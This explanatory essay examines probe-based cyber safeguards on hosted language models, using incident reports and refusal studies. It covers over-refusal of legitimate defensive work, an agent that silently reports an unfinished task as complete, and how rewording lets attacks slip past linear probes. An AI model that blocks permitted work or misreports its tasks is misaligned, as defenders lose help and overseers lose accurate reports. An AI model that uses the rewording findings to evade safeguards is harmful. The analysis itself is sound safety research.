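# Why probe-based cyber safeguards block legitimate security research and can be passed by rewording

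## What is a probe-gated stack, and what happens to a security request inside it?

Large language models can do much computer security work, such as finding flaws in source code, explaining how malware behaves and sorting through the records of a break-in. Attackers can use the same abilities, so the companies that run the most capable models screen security requests, and some now do part of the screening with probes. A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally while processing a text to score that text for one property, here cyber misuse.

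A probe produces a score, and it becomes part of a gate when that score helps determine whether the system answers a request, blocks it, reroutes it to a weaker model or holds it for review. The stack is the gate plus the other safeguards around it: the model's own training, further classifiers, rules on who may use which model, and later checks for patterns of misuse. In a probe-gated stack, the probe scores every request, and most requests never go to another classifier.

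### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations. Activations depend on context, so "kill" has different activations in a note about stopping a computer process than in a crime novel. A classifier that uses activations therefore has more information than one that matches keywords.

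The simplest kind is the linear probe. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use it as a baseline for more elaborate designs. Take the activations from one layer in the middle of the model and call them x₁ to xₙ, one list for each of the text's n tokens. Multiply each list, entry by entry, with a list of weights w of the same length and add up the products. This gives one number per token, written w·x. Average these numbers over the tokens, add a constant b, and convert the result to a score p between 0 and 1:

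p = σ( (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n + b ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If p exceeds a threshold τ, the gate acts.

The values of w and b come from training. Developers collect texts, label each one harmful (1) or harmless (0), run them all through the model, store the activations, and adjust w and b until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. The model itself doesn't change. Nobody gives the probe a definition of misuse. Training points the weights along whatever direction in activation space best separates the two groups of examples. A linear probe scores a text only by how far its average activation lies along this probe direction, so two texts that lie equally far along it get the same score, however much they differ in other respects.

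Suppose, with invented numbers, that w·x averages 3.0 over a text and b is −2.0, so the sum is 1.0 and the score is 0.73. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would act on this text, but one with a threshold of 0.8 would let it pass. The developer sets the threshold as a matter of policy and can change it without retraining anything.

Deployed probes often score text differently from a plain average over a finished prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) computes a new score at every token while the model writes its answer, so a gate of this kind can stop an answer halfway. During training, it averages over a sliding window of tokens so that one stray high value does not mark a whole exchange as harmful.

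### One log on its way through the stack

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the responders wanted language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This required sending large volumes of real attack commands and exploit payloads to commercial models, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

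Hugging Face did not name the providers or specify the type of safeguard, and Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) does not name the model either. A probe, another classifier, or the model's own training may have caused the block, so the case is not evidence about probes in particular. It still provides a realistic request to follow through a stack whose layout is public.

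Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published such a layout in its *System Card* (2026). The card covers Claude Mythos 5, which only a few vetted partners may use, and Claude Fable 5, the version for the general public. Suppose a responder pastes part of an attacker's log into a conversation with Fable 5 and asks for a timeline.

1. The model processes the text and in doing so computes activations for every token, those of the attack commands included.
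2. A probe scores the activations. It screens all traffic, so the responder's request gets the same treatment as a request for a recipe. If the score stays low, the responder receives Fable 5's answer.
3. If the score is high, the probe escalates the conversation to a second classifier, a separate language model that Anthropic trained on harmful cyber exchanges. The second classifier's output and the probe's score together settle whether to block.
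4. After a block, most interfaces send the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the responder gets a fallback answer from it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the user receives a notice when this happens.
5. Whatever the outcome, the company may look at the exchange again later, when it analyses past traffic for patterns of misuse.

The fallback model changes as new models appear. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, requests that set off the biology classifiers already fall back to Opus 5.

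Most of the tokens in the responder's message come from the attacker. If the question is 30 tokens long and the log is 6,000, the question contributes about half a percent of the terms in a plain average over tokens. The second classifier is a language model and can in principle weigh the question against the log, but it receives only what the probe escalates.

### Refusals, blocks and the two errors

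A responder who gets no useful answer may not know whether the model refused or an external gate blocked the exchange. The model writes a refusal because its training has made such a reply likely. A gate can stop or divert the exchange regardless of what the model has written or would have written. Anthropic concedes that its users experience the gate's deliberate caution as the model refusing. But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, and they differ in what they will do for a security researcher because of the extra safeguards around Fable 5.

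To change a refusal, a developer has to retrain the model or alter its instructions, but they can change a block by adjusting the threshold or improving the classifier. The difference also affects measurement, because anyone who counts failed requests to a commercial product counts refusals and blocks together unless the product labels them.

Against the true nature of a request, the gate's decision has four possible outcomes.

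| | The gate lets the request pass | The gate stops or reroutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate request | Correct pass | False block |
| Harmful request | Miss | Correct block |

Rerouting is a mild false block, since the responder still gets an answer from the weaker model. Escalation to a second classifier is not an error for the user if that classifier clears the request. Some false blocks are intentional. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, do legitimate work, but Anthropic intends Fable 5's gate to block most of it. These still count as false blocks in the table, which classifies by the nature of the request rather than the developer's intent.

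The false-block rate is the share of legitimate requests that the gate stops, and the miss rate is the share of harmful requests that it lets through. The false-block rate depends on which legitimate requests one counts. Because most traffic has nothing to do with security, the rate can be tiny over all traffic even when the gate stops a large part of incident responders' work.

### Why developers use probes

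Probes began as a research tool. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained linear classifiers on the layers of image-recognition networks to measure how well each layer separated the images by class. In ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell from 99 percent on the raw image to 31 percent near the final layer. They compared probes to thermometers and kept the measurements from influencing the model.

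Nobody had a reason to fool a probe in 2016, but that changed when developers began acting on its output. In 2025 Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, proposed using probes to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. In February 2026 Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced cyber-specific probes for Claude Opus 4.6. At first these detected misuse, but the team raised the possibility of blocking in real time and warned that this would create friction for legitimate research. Google uses probes against cyber misuse in its Gemini models, and by June Anthropic was using one to screen all of Fable 5's traffic.

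Cost is much of the reason for using probes. Kramár and colleagues point out that having a second language model judge every request could double the cost if that model is about as capable as the first. A probe reuses activations that the first model has to compute anyway, so a linear probe adds only one multiplication per activation entry and some addition.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, measured how much computation probes save on a related task, detecting conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. Their probes ran on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, and ranked conversations about as well as separate language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, with roughly a millionth of the computation. Whole systems that use probes also need less computation. According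 to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's earlier classifiers, which used no probes, added 23.7 percent to the computation, while the successor, which runs a probe first, added about 1 percent.

Probes take little compute, but McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither a probe nor a language-model monitor could be used alone where its false alarms affect users directly. When they set the threshold to flag 1 percent of harmless conversations, their best probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55 percent. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, that probe would wrongly block 10,000 of them while catching fewer than half of the high-stakes requests.

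A cascade avoids part of the problem. A classifier that uses little compute passes only suspicious cases to one that uses more, so a false alarm at the first stage takes some extra computation but users don't notice it. Developers can then set the first threshold low and catch more. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* works this way and flagged only 0.05 percent of real traffic. But that system screens for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few ordinary users ask about, so the figure is a poor guide to how a cyber gate affects people who work on security all day.

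### Why cybersecurity is a hard case

Harmful cyber requests closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones, as Kramár and colleagues note, and share some features with everyday programming. The overlap arises because defensive work often involves the same code and techniques as attacks. To show that a flaw is serious, a researcher often writes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and an attacker needs the same code. Malware analysts take apart malicious programs line by line. Penetration testers, with the owner's permission, steal passwords and move from machine to machine inside a network.

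Anthropic sorts cyber activity into four classes for its classifiers: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Dual use means that an answer serves both defence and attack. Exploit development and penetration testing are high-risk dual use, and Fable 5's gate is supposed to block them until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors. Its September 2026 successor, Fable 5.1, broadly keeps this policy, but Anthropic reports that it allows some vulnerability discovery. Log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering are classed as benign, and the classifiers are not meant to block them.

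Such a list is hard to apply to the responder's log. Incident response is benign, but the pasted log includes the attacker's command-and-control traffic, which is used to steer compromised machines, and building a channel for such traffic is on the prohibited list. A classifier has to give one score to text that contains both the benign request and the attack traffic. Anthropic says that legitimate high-risk work differs from harmful work in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A user can state both facts in a prompt but cannot prove either there, and activations computed from the prompt alone add no proof.

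### Two kinds of evaluation

The stack evaluates each prompt by giving it a score and an outcome. Security researchers evaluate models and systems by giving a model a task, such as breaking into a practice network, to learn what it can do, or by attacking its safeguards to learn where they fail. When researchers work with a gated model, the stack evaluates every prompt they use in these tests.

ExploitBench, a test of the second kind, asks a model to build exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. This was intended, since exploit development is one of the things the safeguards are meant to stop. But a researcher who ran the test on the public product would largely measure the fallback model. Because the classifiers fire so consistently on such tests, Anthropic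 describes Fable 5's performance on cyber tasks as nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8, so it published no separate cyber capability results for Fable 5. To show what the underlying model can do, the company tested Mythos 5 with the safeguards off, an option unavailable to researchers outside the small group with access to that model.

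## How much legitimate security work is blocked?

The most detailed published count covers models' own refusals, not blocks by probes or any other gate. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) analyzed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the prompts come from the defending side of a sanctioned event, so the researchers count every refusal as help denied to a legitimate user.

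### Refusals in a student defence competition

Each conversation consists of one prompt and one reply from one of three models released in 2024. The team identified refusals by searching the replies for typical phrases, such as statements that the model could not help, references to policy and warnings about misuse. They counted flat refusals, polite deflections and answers too vague to act on all as refusals. By this measure, 291 conversations (12.2 percent) ended in a refusal, and the rate varied widely between models and kinds of prompt.

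| Conversations | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 6.6% |
| Prompt contains an attack word | 30.5% |
| Prompt contains none | 11.2% |
| User states authorization | 21.8% |
| User does not | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
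| Log analysis | 0% |

The overall figure of 12.2 percent is probably too high. Three of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand and found refusals in 35 percent of them, while the phrase search had found refusals in 50 percent. Reducing the overall figure by the same ratio gives about 8.5 percent. This estimate is rough because the hand-labelled sample evidently contained far more refusals than the dataset as a whole.

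Some of the refusals were also understandable. In the paper's example of a refused prompt, a student asks for a tool to use in a competition try-out. The tool would try default passwords on every web application in a network. The student's purpose is innocent, but an attacker could use the same tool.

The refusal rates by task depend on how the team sorted the prompts. They used keywords and put each prompt into the first category that matched, with log analysis last in the order. A student's question about a log with signs of malware or a breach therefore counted under malware analysis or incident response. This makes the zero refusal rate for log analysis weak evidence of how often questions about logs full of attack commands are refused. The paper also doesn't give the number of prompts per category, so the 43.8 percent for system hardening could be 7 refusals out of 16 or 70 out of 160.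 Hardening means closing the weak points in a system's configuration, and its top refusal rate is surprising because it requires less discussion of attacks than malware analysis does.

### Attack words and stated authorization

Campbell and colleagues focus largely on vocabulary. They found that models refused prompts containing any of 11 listed words, among them "exploit", "payload" and "shell", 2.72 times as often as the rest. They split existing prompts by whether they contained a listed word. They did not pair each prompt with a neutrally worded one of the same meaning, although the abstract's description of the two groups as "semantically equivalent" suggests they did. A student who writes "exploit" is probably asking for something different from one who doesn't, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the word from the effect of the task.

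Given the published refusal rates and the overall average of 12.2 percent, only about 5 percent of the prompts, roughly 120, can have contained a listed word. Those prompts would account for about 37 of the 291 refusals, and the other 250 or so fell on prompts with none of the words. Prompts with attack vocabulary were more likely to be refused, but they made up a small share of all refusals.

The team also trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models had refused. A classifier given only whether a prompt contained attack words or a statement of authorization reached an AUROC of 0.572. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random refused prompt above a random answered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A classifier that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content, reached 0.827. Refused prompts also lay close together. Models had refused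 32.7 percent of the ten nearest neighbours of a refused prompt, against 12.3 percent for an answered one. Refusals seem to depend more on subject matter than on single words, so a defender who works on an often-refused subject can expect repeated refusals.

Models refused more often when students indicated that they had authorization, either by mentioning the competition or by saying they were on the blue team, the defending side. The researchers suggest that such statements may mark a request as sensitive, or that the models may have learned that attackers often claim permission they don't have.

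Here the team did test a rewording, by having a language model remove the statement of authorization and keep the technical content. The refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent. By the same kind of arithmetic as above, around 135 prompts contained such a statement, so the fall amounts to about eleven refusals. The paper describes the rewritten prompts as ones that models had refused, and it mentions no control in which the team resent them unchanged. Models often answer differently on a second try, so the retry itself may explain part of the fall. The paper's highest refusal rate, 50 percent for prompts with both an attack word and a statement of authorization, seems to come from about ten prompts.

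No comparable test exists for the attack words. An appendix is presented as one, but its instructions tell the rewriting model to keep the attack words and remove only the authorization. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a summary for Scale AI's website, Campbell (2026) adds that models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a defender described damage already under way, but he gives no figures.

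It is unclear how far these rates apply to a system gated by a probe, because they are based on replies from three older models, not on probe scores. A gate can only add to the refusals a model already makes.

### The lockout at Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face is a single case, but the stakes were higher than in a student competition. A malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's processing machines. From there the attacker stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face describes many thousands of automated actions across many short-lived computing environments, far too many for a person to read through quickly.

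When the responders gave the attacker's log to hosted models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The company said the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also meant that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials in the log left the company's systems.

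The company advised other defenders to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. It also wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and passed its feedback on to the providers.

Others drew a broader conclusion. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, who cited the case as a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that defenders in an active incident need tools that will examine malicious payloads without getting their accounts flagged. Hugging Face builds its business around open models, and Delangue had previously spoken out against restricting them.

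The public record doesn't show which safeguard stopped the requests or how many requests the team sent, so this case can't be used to calculate how often legitimate work is blocked. Hugging Face's disclosure attributed the block to the providers' guardrails and reported no delay. Later accounts are more definite. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, wrote in its August 2026 essay *The safety penalty* that the model refused the request and that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed the response.

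### Blocked log reviews at Cisco Talos

Cisco Talos also published a count that month, from a test of 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings from Anthropic and OpenAI on a single task. The model received 80,054 records from a simulated company network and had to judge, with ordinary command-line tools, whether they were real or synthetic. Talos chose the task because it is easy to score and uses much the same techniques as the first examination of an incident. It planned five rounds for each combination. In each round, four copies of the model reviewed the data in four roles, such as threat hunter or network analyst.

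The comparison does not include Claude Fable 5. In early tests, the safeguards blocked 21 of 31 attempts, including all eight at the highest reasoning setting. At every setting, at least one of the four roles failed to deliver a report. The 31 attempts, which include retries, covered 20 planned reviews, ten of which eventually produced a report.

Since Anthropic classes log analysis as benign, these blocks look like errors under its own policy. They are also the closest public parallel, on a named model, to the problem the Hugging Face responders faced. But the count comes from one dataset and one task, and Talos does not separate blocks by a classifier from refusals by the model. The team stressed that it had used an account in Anthropic's verification programme, which loosens the safeguards for security professionals. But according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the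 programme covered Opus and Sonnet models before Anthropic extended it in October, so the account may have made no difference for Fable 5.

Other models had far less trouble. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all five rounds at each of six settings, although retries were allowed and could hide an occasional block. Claude Sonnet 5 had no blocks or refusals at low and medium reasoning effort, one at high effort, four at the next level and five at the maximum. One possible explanation is that longer reasoning produces more text and usually involves more steps, which gives a safeguard more chances to act. Talos did not test this, but it would also help explain why the results differed from those of the competition study, where each log question was a single short exchange.

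### What practitioners report

User complaints show which kinds of work safeguards block, but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar requests went through and people seldom report work that goes smoothly.

Many of the complaints about Anthropic's models date from the release of Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which relays reporting by The Register, counts over 30 reports that month from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Some concerned teaching material for security courses, and others came from users whose approved exemptions for cyber work the system did not recognize. In a forum thread for the code editor Cursor, *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a reply on Cursor's behalf confirmed that Opus 4.7 had noticeably stricter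 filters than Opus 4.6 and that Cursor was seeing many false positives on legitimate code.

Fable 5 returned to the market in July with tighter safeguards. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Katie Moussouris objects that the model now falls back to Opus 4.8 during coding, debugging and other defensive tasks. Moussouris runs Luta Security, which helps organizations manage vulnerabilities, and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing them. Anthropic has acknowledged that the change flags benign requests more often in routine coding and debugging, which she calls "the daily work of defense". Her post gives no count or example of blocked security requests, and its only concrete case is a question about bees that set off the biology filter.

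Users of OpenAI's programming tool Codex report similar problems. The developer Vaughan (2026) lists at least ten substantial complaints made between April and July by people who were maintaining servers, writing internal documentation or defending their own code repositories. One user called the application "operationally unusable" for blue-team work.

Blasting News' *IA e cybersecurity* (2026) mentions a researcher, Giuseppe Cali, who has no trouble with the limits because he uses AI only for the first stage of reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form). In the same article, an anonymous researcher complains that the models are almost unusable for offensive research without verified access. The two accounts are consistent because developers intend to block much of the second researcher's work but little of Cali's.

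Some complaints are therefore about blocks the policy intends and others are about mistakes, and users often cannot tell which kind they have encountered. Mistakes still occur after users are verified, and Anthropic warns in its guidance for approved users that they may still meet "model refusals and classifier blocks for allowed security work".

### Why a small rate matters in a long session

Much security work takes many turns. An analyst asks a question, reads the answer and asks the next one, and an agent may go through dozens of steps without a person. A false-block rate that looks small for one turn grows over such a session. If the gate wrongly stops a share f of legitimate turns, and each turn is independent of the others, the chance of at least one false block in n turns is

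1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a false-block rate of f = 1 percent per turn and sessions of n = 50 turns, the probability of at least one false block is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.395, so about 39 percent of sessions are interrupted. At 200 turns, 87 percent are. To keep interruptions below 5 percent of 50-turn sessions, a developer would need a false-block rate of about 0.1 percent per turn.

The assumption that false blocks are independent across turns is probably wrong, because turns in the same session deal with the same material and the competition study found that refusals cluster by content. The average could still be 1 percent per turn if all the false blocks fell on the 2 percent of sessions that deal with live malware, and the gate stopped every second turn in them. Only those sessions would be interrupted, but they would be unusable from the start. The same average can therefore mean occasional interruptions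 for many users or a lockout for a few, and the Hugging Face case looks more like a lockout.

One false block can also make later ones more likely. *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) cites users for whom a single flag persisted through later, unrelated conversations, even after they had logged out and back in.

### What a false block costs

A block first of all delays the analyst, who has to rephrase the request, change models or do the work by hand, possibly while an attacker is still active. An automated process has fewer options. Campbell and colleagues point out that an agent without a way to retry may fail silently and report a task as complete when it has left the system exposed. Cisco Talos wrote in its late August newsletter that the process should call in a person when a model refuses, but that the wait gives the attacker time to finish.

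No one knows how much time defenders lose to refusals in practice. Campbell and colleagues planned to check whether teams that received more refusals scored worse in the competition, but their paper reports no result. Cisco Talos recommends that security teams record their own refusal rates, which would at least provide figures for individual workplaces.

Blocking security work also leaves some flaws unverified. Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security firm NCC Group, explains the problem in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026). A suspected vulnerability may sit in code that no attacker can reach, depend on a rare configuration or not have the effect the researcher fears. To find out, the researcher has to try to exploit it under controlled conditions. Developers can use the result to judge how urgent a repair is, and repeating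 the attempt after the repair shows whether it worked. If a safeguard allows the search for flaws but blocks exploitation, the researcher can end up with a list of suspected vulnerabilities and no good way to rank them.

According to the same article, identical requests can get a full answer one day and a shortened answer or a refusal another, even for verified users. A team that cannot predict whether a tool will work has to prepare a substitute anyway.

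That substitute is often an open-weight model. Chris Thompson, head of the security company RemoteThreat, argues that the restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese models such as the GLM family, which they can download and use without approval. Security teams also have a reason to work locally even when nothing is blocked, which is to keep their findings confidential. Paolo Stagno, technical director of Crowdfense, says that his colleagues use hosted models mostly for reverse engineering, but search for vulnerabilities and develop exploits on local machines so that the material stays in-house. An undisclosed flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and a leak could expose users before a fix exists.

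Running a capable model also takes money and skill. Cisco Talos notes that graphics processors can take months to obtain and that most security teams lack the staff to operate a large model. It suggests that teams rent managed infrastructure for a model they choose, or use a hosted model for daily work and send only the refused requests to a local one. Hugging Face could switch models during an incident because hosting models is its business. A hospital or a small firm probably could not, so the same false block harms them more.

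Talos and Campbell et al. both argue that safeguards burden defenders but not attackers, who can choose a model that doesn't refuse. The competition data cannot test this, because they contain no attackers' prompts. The argument is strongest where open models are about as capable as hosted ones. Forlini cites a Business Insider report that GLM-5.2 was on a par with Claude Opus 4.8, the model Fable 5 falls back to. If so, an attacker diverted to Opus 4.8 loses little by switching to GLM-5.2, but neither model can do what Fable 5 could without its safeguard. The safeguard then still keeps some capability from attackers, and keeps the same capability from every defender it stops by mistake.

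When defenders move their work to local machines, the provider loses examples of the legitimate requests that its classifiers most often get wrong. It could have used those examples to find and correct false blocks.

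## Why does the same probe block defenders and miss reworded attacks?

Attack vocabulary and harmful purpose usually occur together in a probe's training examples. If training puts most of the probe's weight on the vocabulary, the probe will block defenders, who use the same terms as attackers, and miss attackers who use other terms. An invented probe with two inputs can show how one set of weights produces both errors.

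### A probe with two inputs

Suppose a model's activations for a text were only two numbers, vocabulary and purpose. Vocabulary ranges from 0 for everyday language to 1 for text full of attack terms. Purpose is 0 if harmless and 1 if harmful. The probe multiplies vocabulary by 0.9 and purpose by 0.1, then adds the results to get a score. For simplicity, it has no constant b and no conversion to a probability. The gate blocks every text that scores above 0.5.

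| Request | Vocabulary | Purpose | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | Correct pass |
| An attack in the usual terms | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | Correct block |
| A defender's malware analysis | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | False block |
| A reworded attack | 0.3 | 1 | 0.37 | Miss |

No other threshold would get both of the last two requests right, because the defender's request scores higher than the reworded attack. The developer would have to raise the threshold to at least 0.90 to let the defender through, and the reworded attack would still pass. Lowering the threshold below 0.37 would stop the attack but still block the defender.

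A developer could easily end up with such a probe without noticing. If the training set contains only recipes and attacks in the usual terms, any two weights that add up to 1 give every recipe a score of 0 and every attack a score of 1. Weights of 0.1 for vocabulary and 0.9 for purpose would also score the other two requests correctly, with 0.10 for the defender and 0.93 for the reworded attack. But since all these weights fit the training set equally well, the ones the probe learns depend on other things, such as which of the two signals is larger in the activations and varies less from text to text.

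Adding the defender's request to the training set, labelled "harmless", changes the probe's weights. The request has the same vocabulary as the ordinary attack and differs only in purpose, so a training method that maximizes the gap between the two classes now puts all the weight on purpose.

The same arithmetic holds for a linear probe with any number of inputs. Its raw score, before the conversion to a probability, is w·x + b, where x is the text's average activation. If a rewording changes x to x + d, the new score is w·(x + d) + b, so the score has changed by

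w·d

In the example, the attacker's rewording lowers vocabulary by 0.7 and doesn't change purpose, so d = (−0.7, 0) and the score falls by 0.63. Turning the defender's request into an attack with the same vocabulary gives d = (0, 1), and the score rises by only 0.1. A complete change of purpose moves the score less than a sixth as far as a partial change of vocabulary.

Any change d has a part along the probe direction and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles adds nothing to w·d, however large it is. A real model's activations have thousands of entries per token, and so thousands of independent directions, but a linear probe uses only one. A second probe helps only if its direction differs in a useful way, which is uncertain if it is trained on the same examples.

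Real activations have no entry labelled "vocabulary" or "purpose". A model may represent purpose along many directions, or differently for each subject. A nonlinear probe's score can also depend on more than one direction, so the formula doesn't apply to it exactly. But if vocabulary and purpose always go together in the training set, training won't favor purpose over vocabulary in a nonlinear probe either.

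### What probes learn from common test collections

In experiments, real probes have behaved much like the invented one. In *False Sense of Security* (2025, published by the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026), Wang, Wei and colleagues trained probes on seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe used the activations of a prompt's last token in the model's last layer. The harmless training examples came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions.

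On new prompts from the same collections, the probes were right at least 98.8 percent of the time. The team then tested them on HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests absent from the training data. Accuracy fell to between 0 and 30.5 percent on HarmBench and between 0.4 and 43.4 percent on AdvBench, so the probes missed more than half of the requests at best and all of them at worst. Larger models didn't help. With BeaverTailsEval as the harmful training data, the probe caught 29 percent of HarmBench on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 13 percent on the 70-billion-parameter version. On Dolly, a collection of harmless prompts that was also absent from the training data, the probes wrongly flagged between 5 and 21 percent.

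Random guessing would have caught half of the harmful requests, so results near zero suggest that the probes had learned a rule that is systematically wrong on the new data. One likely explanation is that the rule relied on the form of the prompt. Alpaca consists of instructions and ForbiddenQuestions of questions, so a probe can separate them by telling questions from instructions. AdvBench's harmful requests are also instructions, so such a probe would classify them as harmless.

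Wang and colleagues ran several further tests to find out what the probes had learned. They first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count how often words and short sequences of words occur in harmful and harmless examples. On prompts from familiar collections, these classifiers reached accuracies of 84 to 100 percent, mostly above 95. If word counts are enough to score 95 percent on such a test, a probe's high score on it is little evidence that the probe detects harm, though this doesn't prove that the probes also rely on words.

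In the next test, the team had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes wrongly labelled between 63 and 92 percent of these cleaned prompts harmful. GPT-4o then rephrased the cleaned prompts without changing their innocent content, and the probes correctly labelled most of them harmless. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless data.

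| Model and collection | Original prompts | Cleaned, same form | Cleaned, new form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b, AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4b, HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

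Part of the error may come from the strangeness of the cleaned prompts. GPT-4o had instructions to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, and some results are barely English. Still, changing the form of the same innocent content changed how the probes classified most of it, which is hard to explain if the probes detected harmful content.

Vocabulary also affected the probes' decisions. XSTest includes harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of its harmless prompts. The team concluded that probes mainly learn instructional patterns and trigger words.

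The choice of layer or classifier made little difference. Probes on the first, middle and last layers caught between 23 and 46 percent of AdvBench, and on one model logistic regression and a small neural network did about as badly on the cleaned prompts as the original classifier. But when the team asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, they answered correctly at least 96.5 percent of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The models could therefore tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in these datasets, but the probes on their activations did not capture that ability. The team does not report this test for the cleaned prompts or XSTest, so it is unclear how well the models would do on prompts meant to mislead.

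Training on one harmless and one harmful collection is close to a worst case, because the probe can use any difference between the two as a shortcut. Probes lose less performance on unfamiliar data when their training data are more varied. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) used 13 collections and tested each one with probes trained on the others. It cites earlier work by Fomin that found a gap of 8 to 16 points in AUROC between familiar and unfamiliar collections. AUROC is not directly comparable to accuracy, because it doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, but a loss of this size is far from the collapse that Wang and colleagues found.

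David and Fomin also recovered up to about 4 points by following the user's message with an instruction to classify it and using the activations at the end of that instruction. Asking for a choice between the meaningless labels A and B improved the ranking as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign", so they don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but lost much of that advantage on an independent set. On that set, they flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold set on one dataset also did not carry over to another. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), the baseline probes flagged players' discussions of game strategy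 because of single words.

Other trained defences have the same weakness. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) tested models fine-tuned to resist malicious instructions. Inserting a single token common in attack data raised false refusals by up to 50 percent.

### The same topic with a different request

The tests above mostly compare harmful requests with harmless ones on other subjects, but defenders and attackers work on the same subject. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tests that situation with 450 pairs of requests, each pair matched in topic and similar in form. One request in each pair asks for a harmful action and the other for legitimate work, such as analysis, moderation or authorized defence. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled all of them by hand. The main results come from 70 pairs, and the other 380 serve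 as checks.

The probes ran on five models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. To fit each probe, Schwarz computed the mean activations for 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and for 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, and used the difference between the two means as the probe direction. Schwarz set the threshold so that 95 percent of another 100 AdvBench requests scored above it, then left both the direction and the threshold unchanged.

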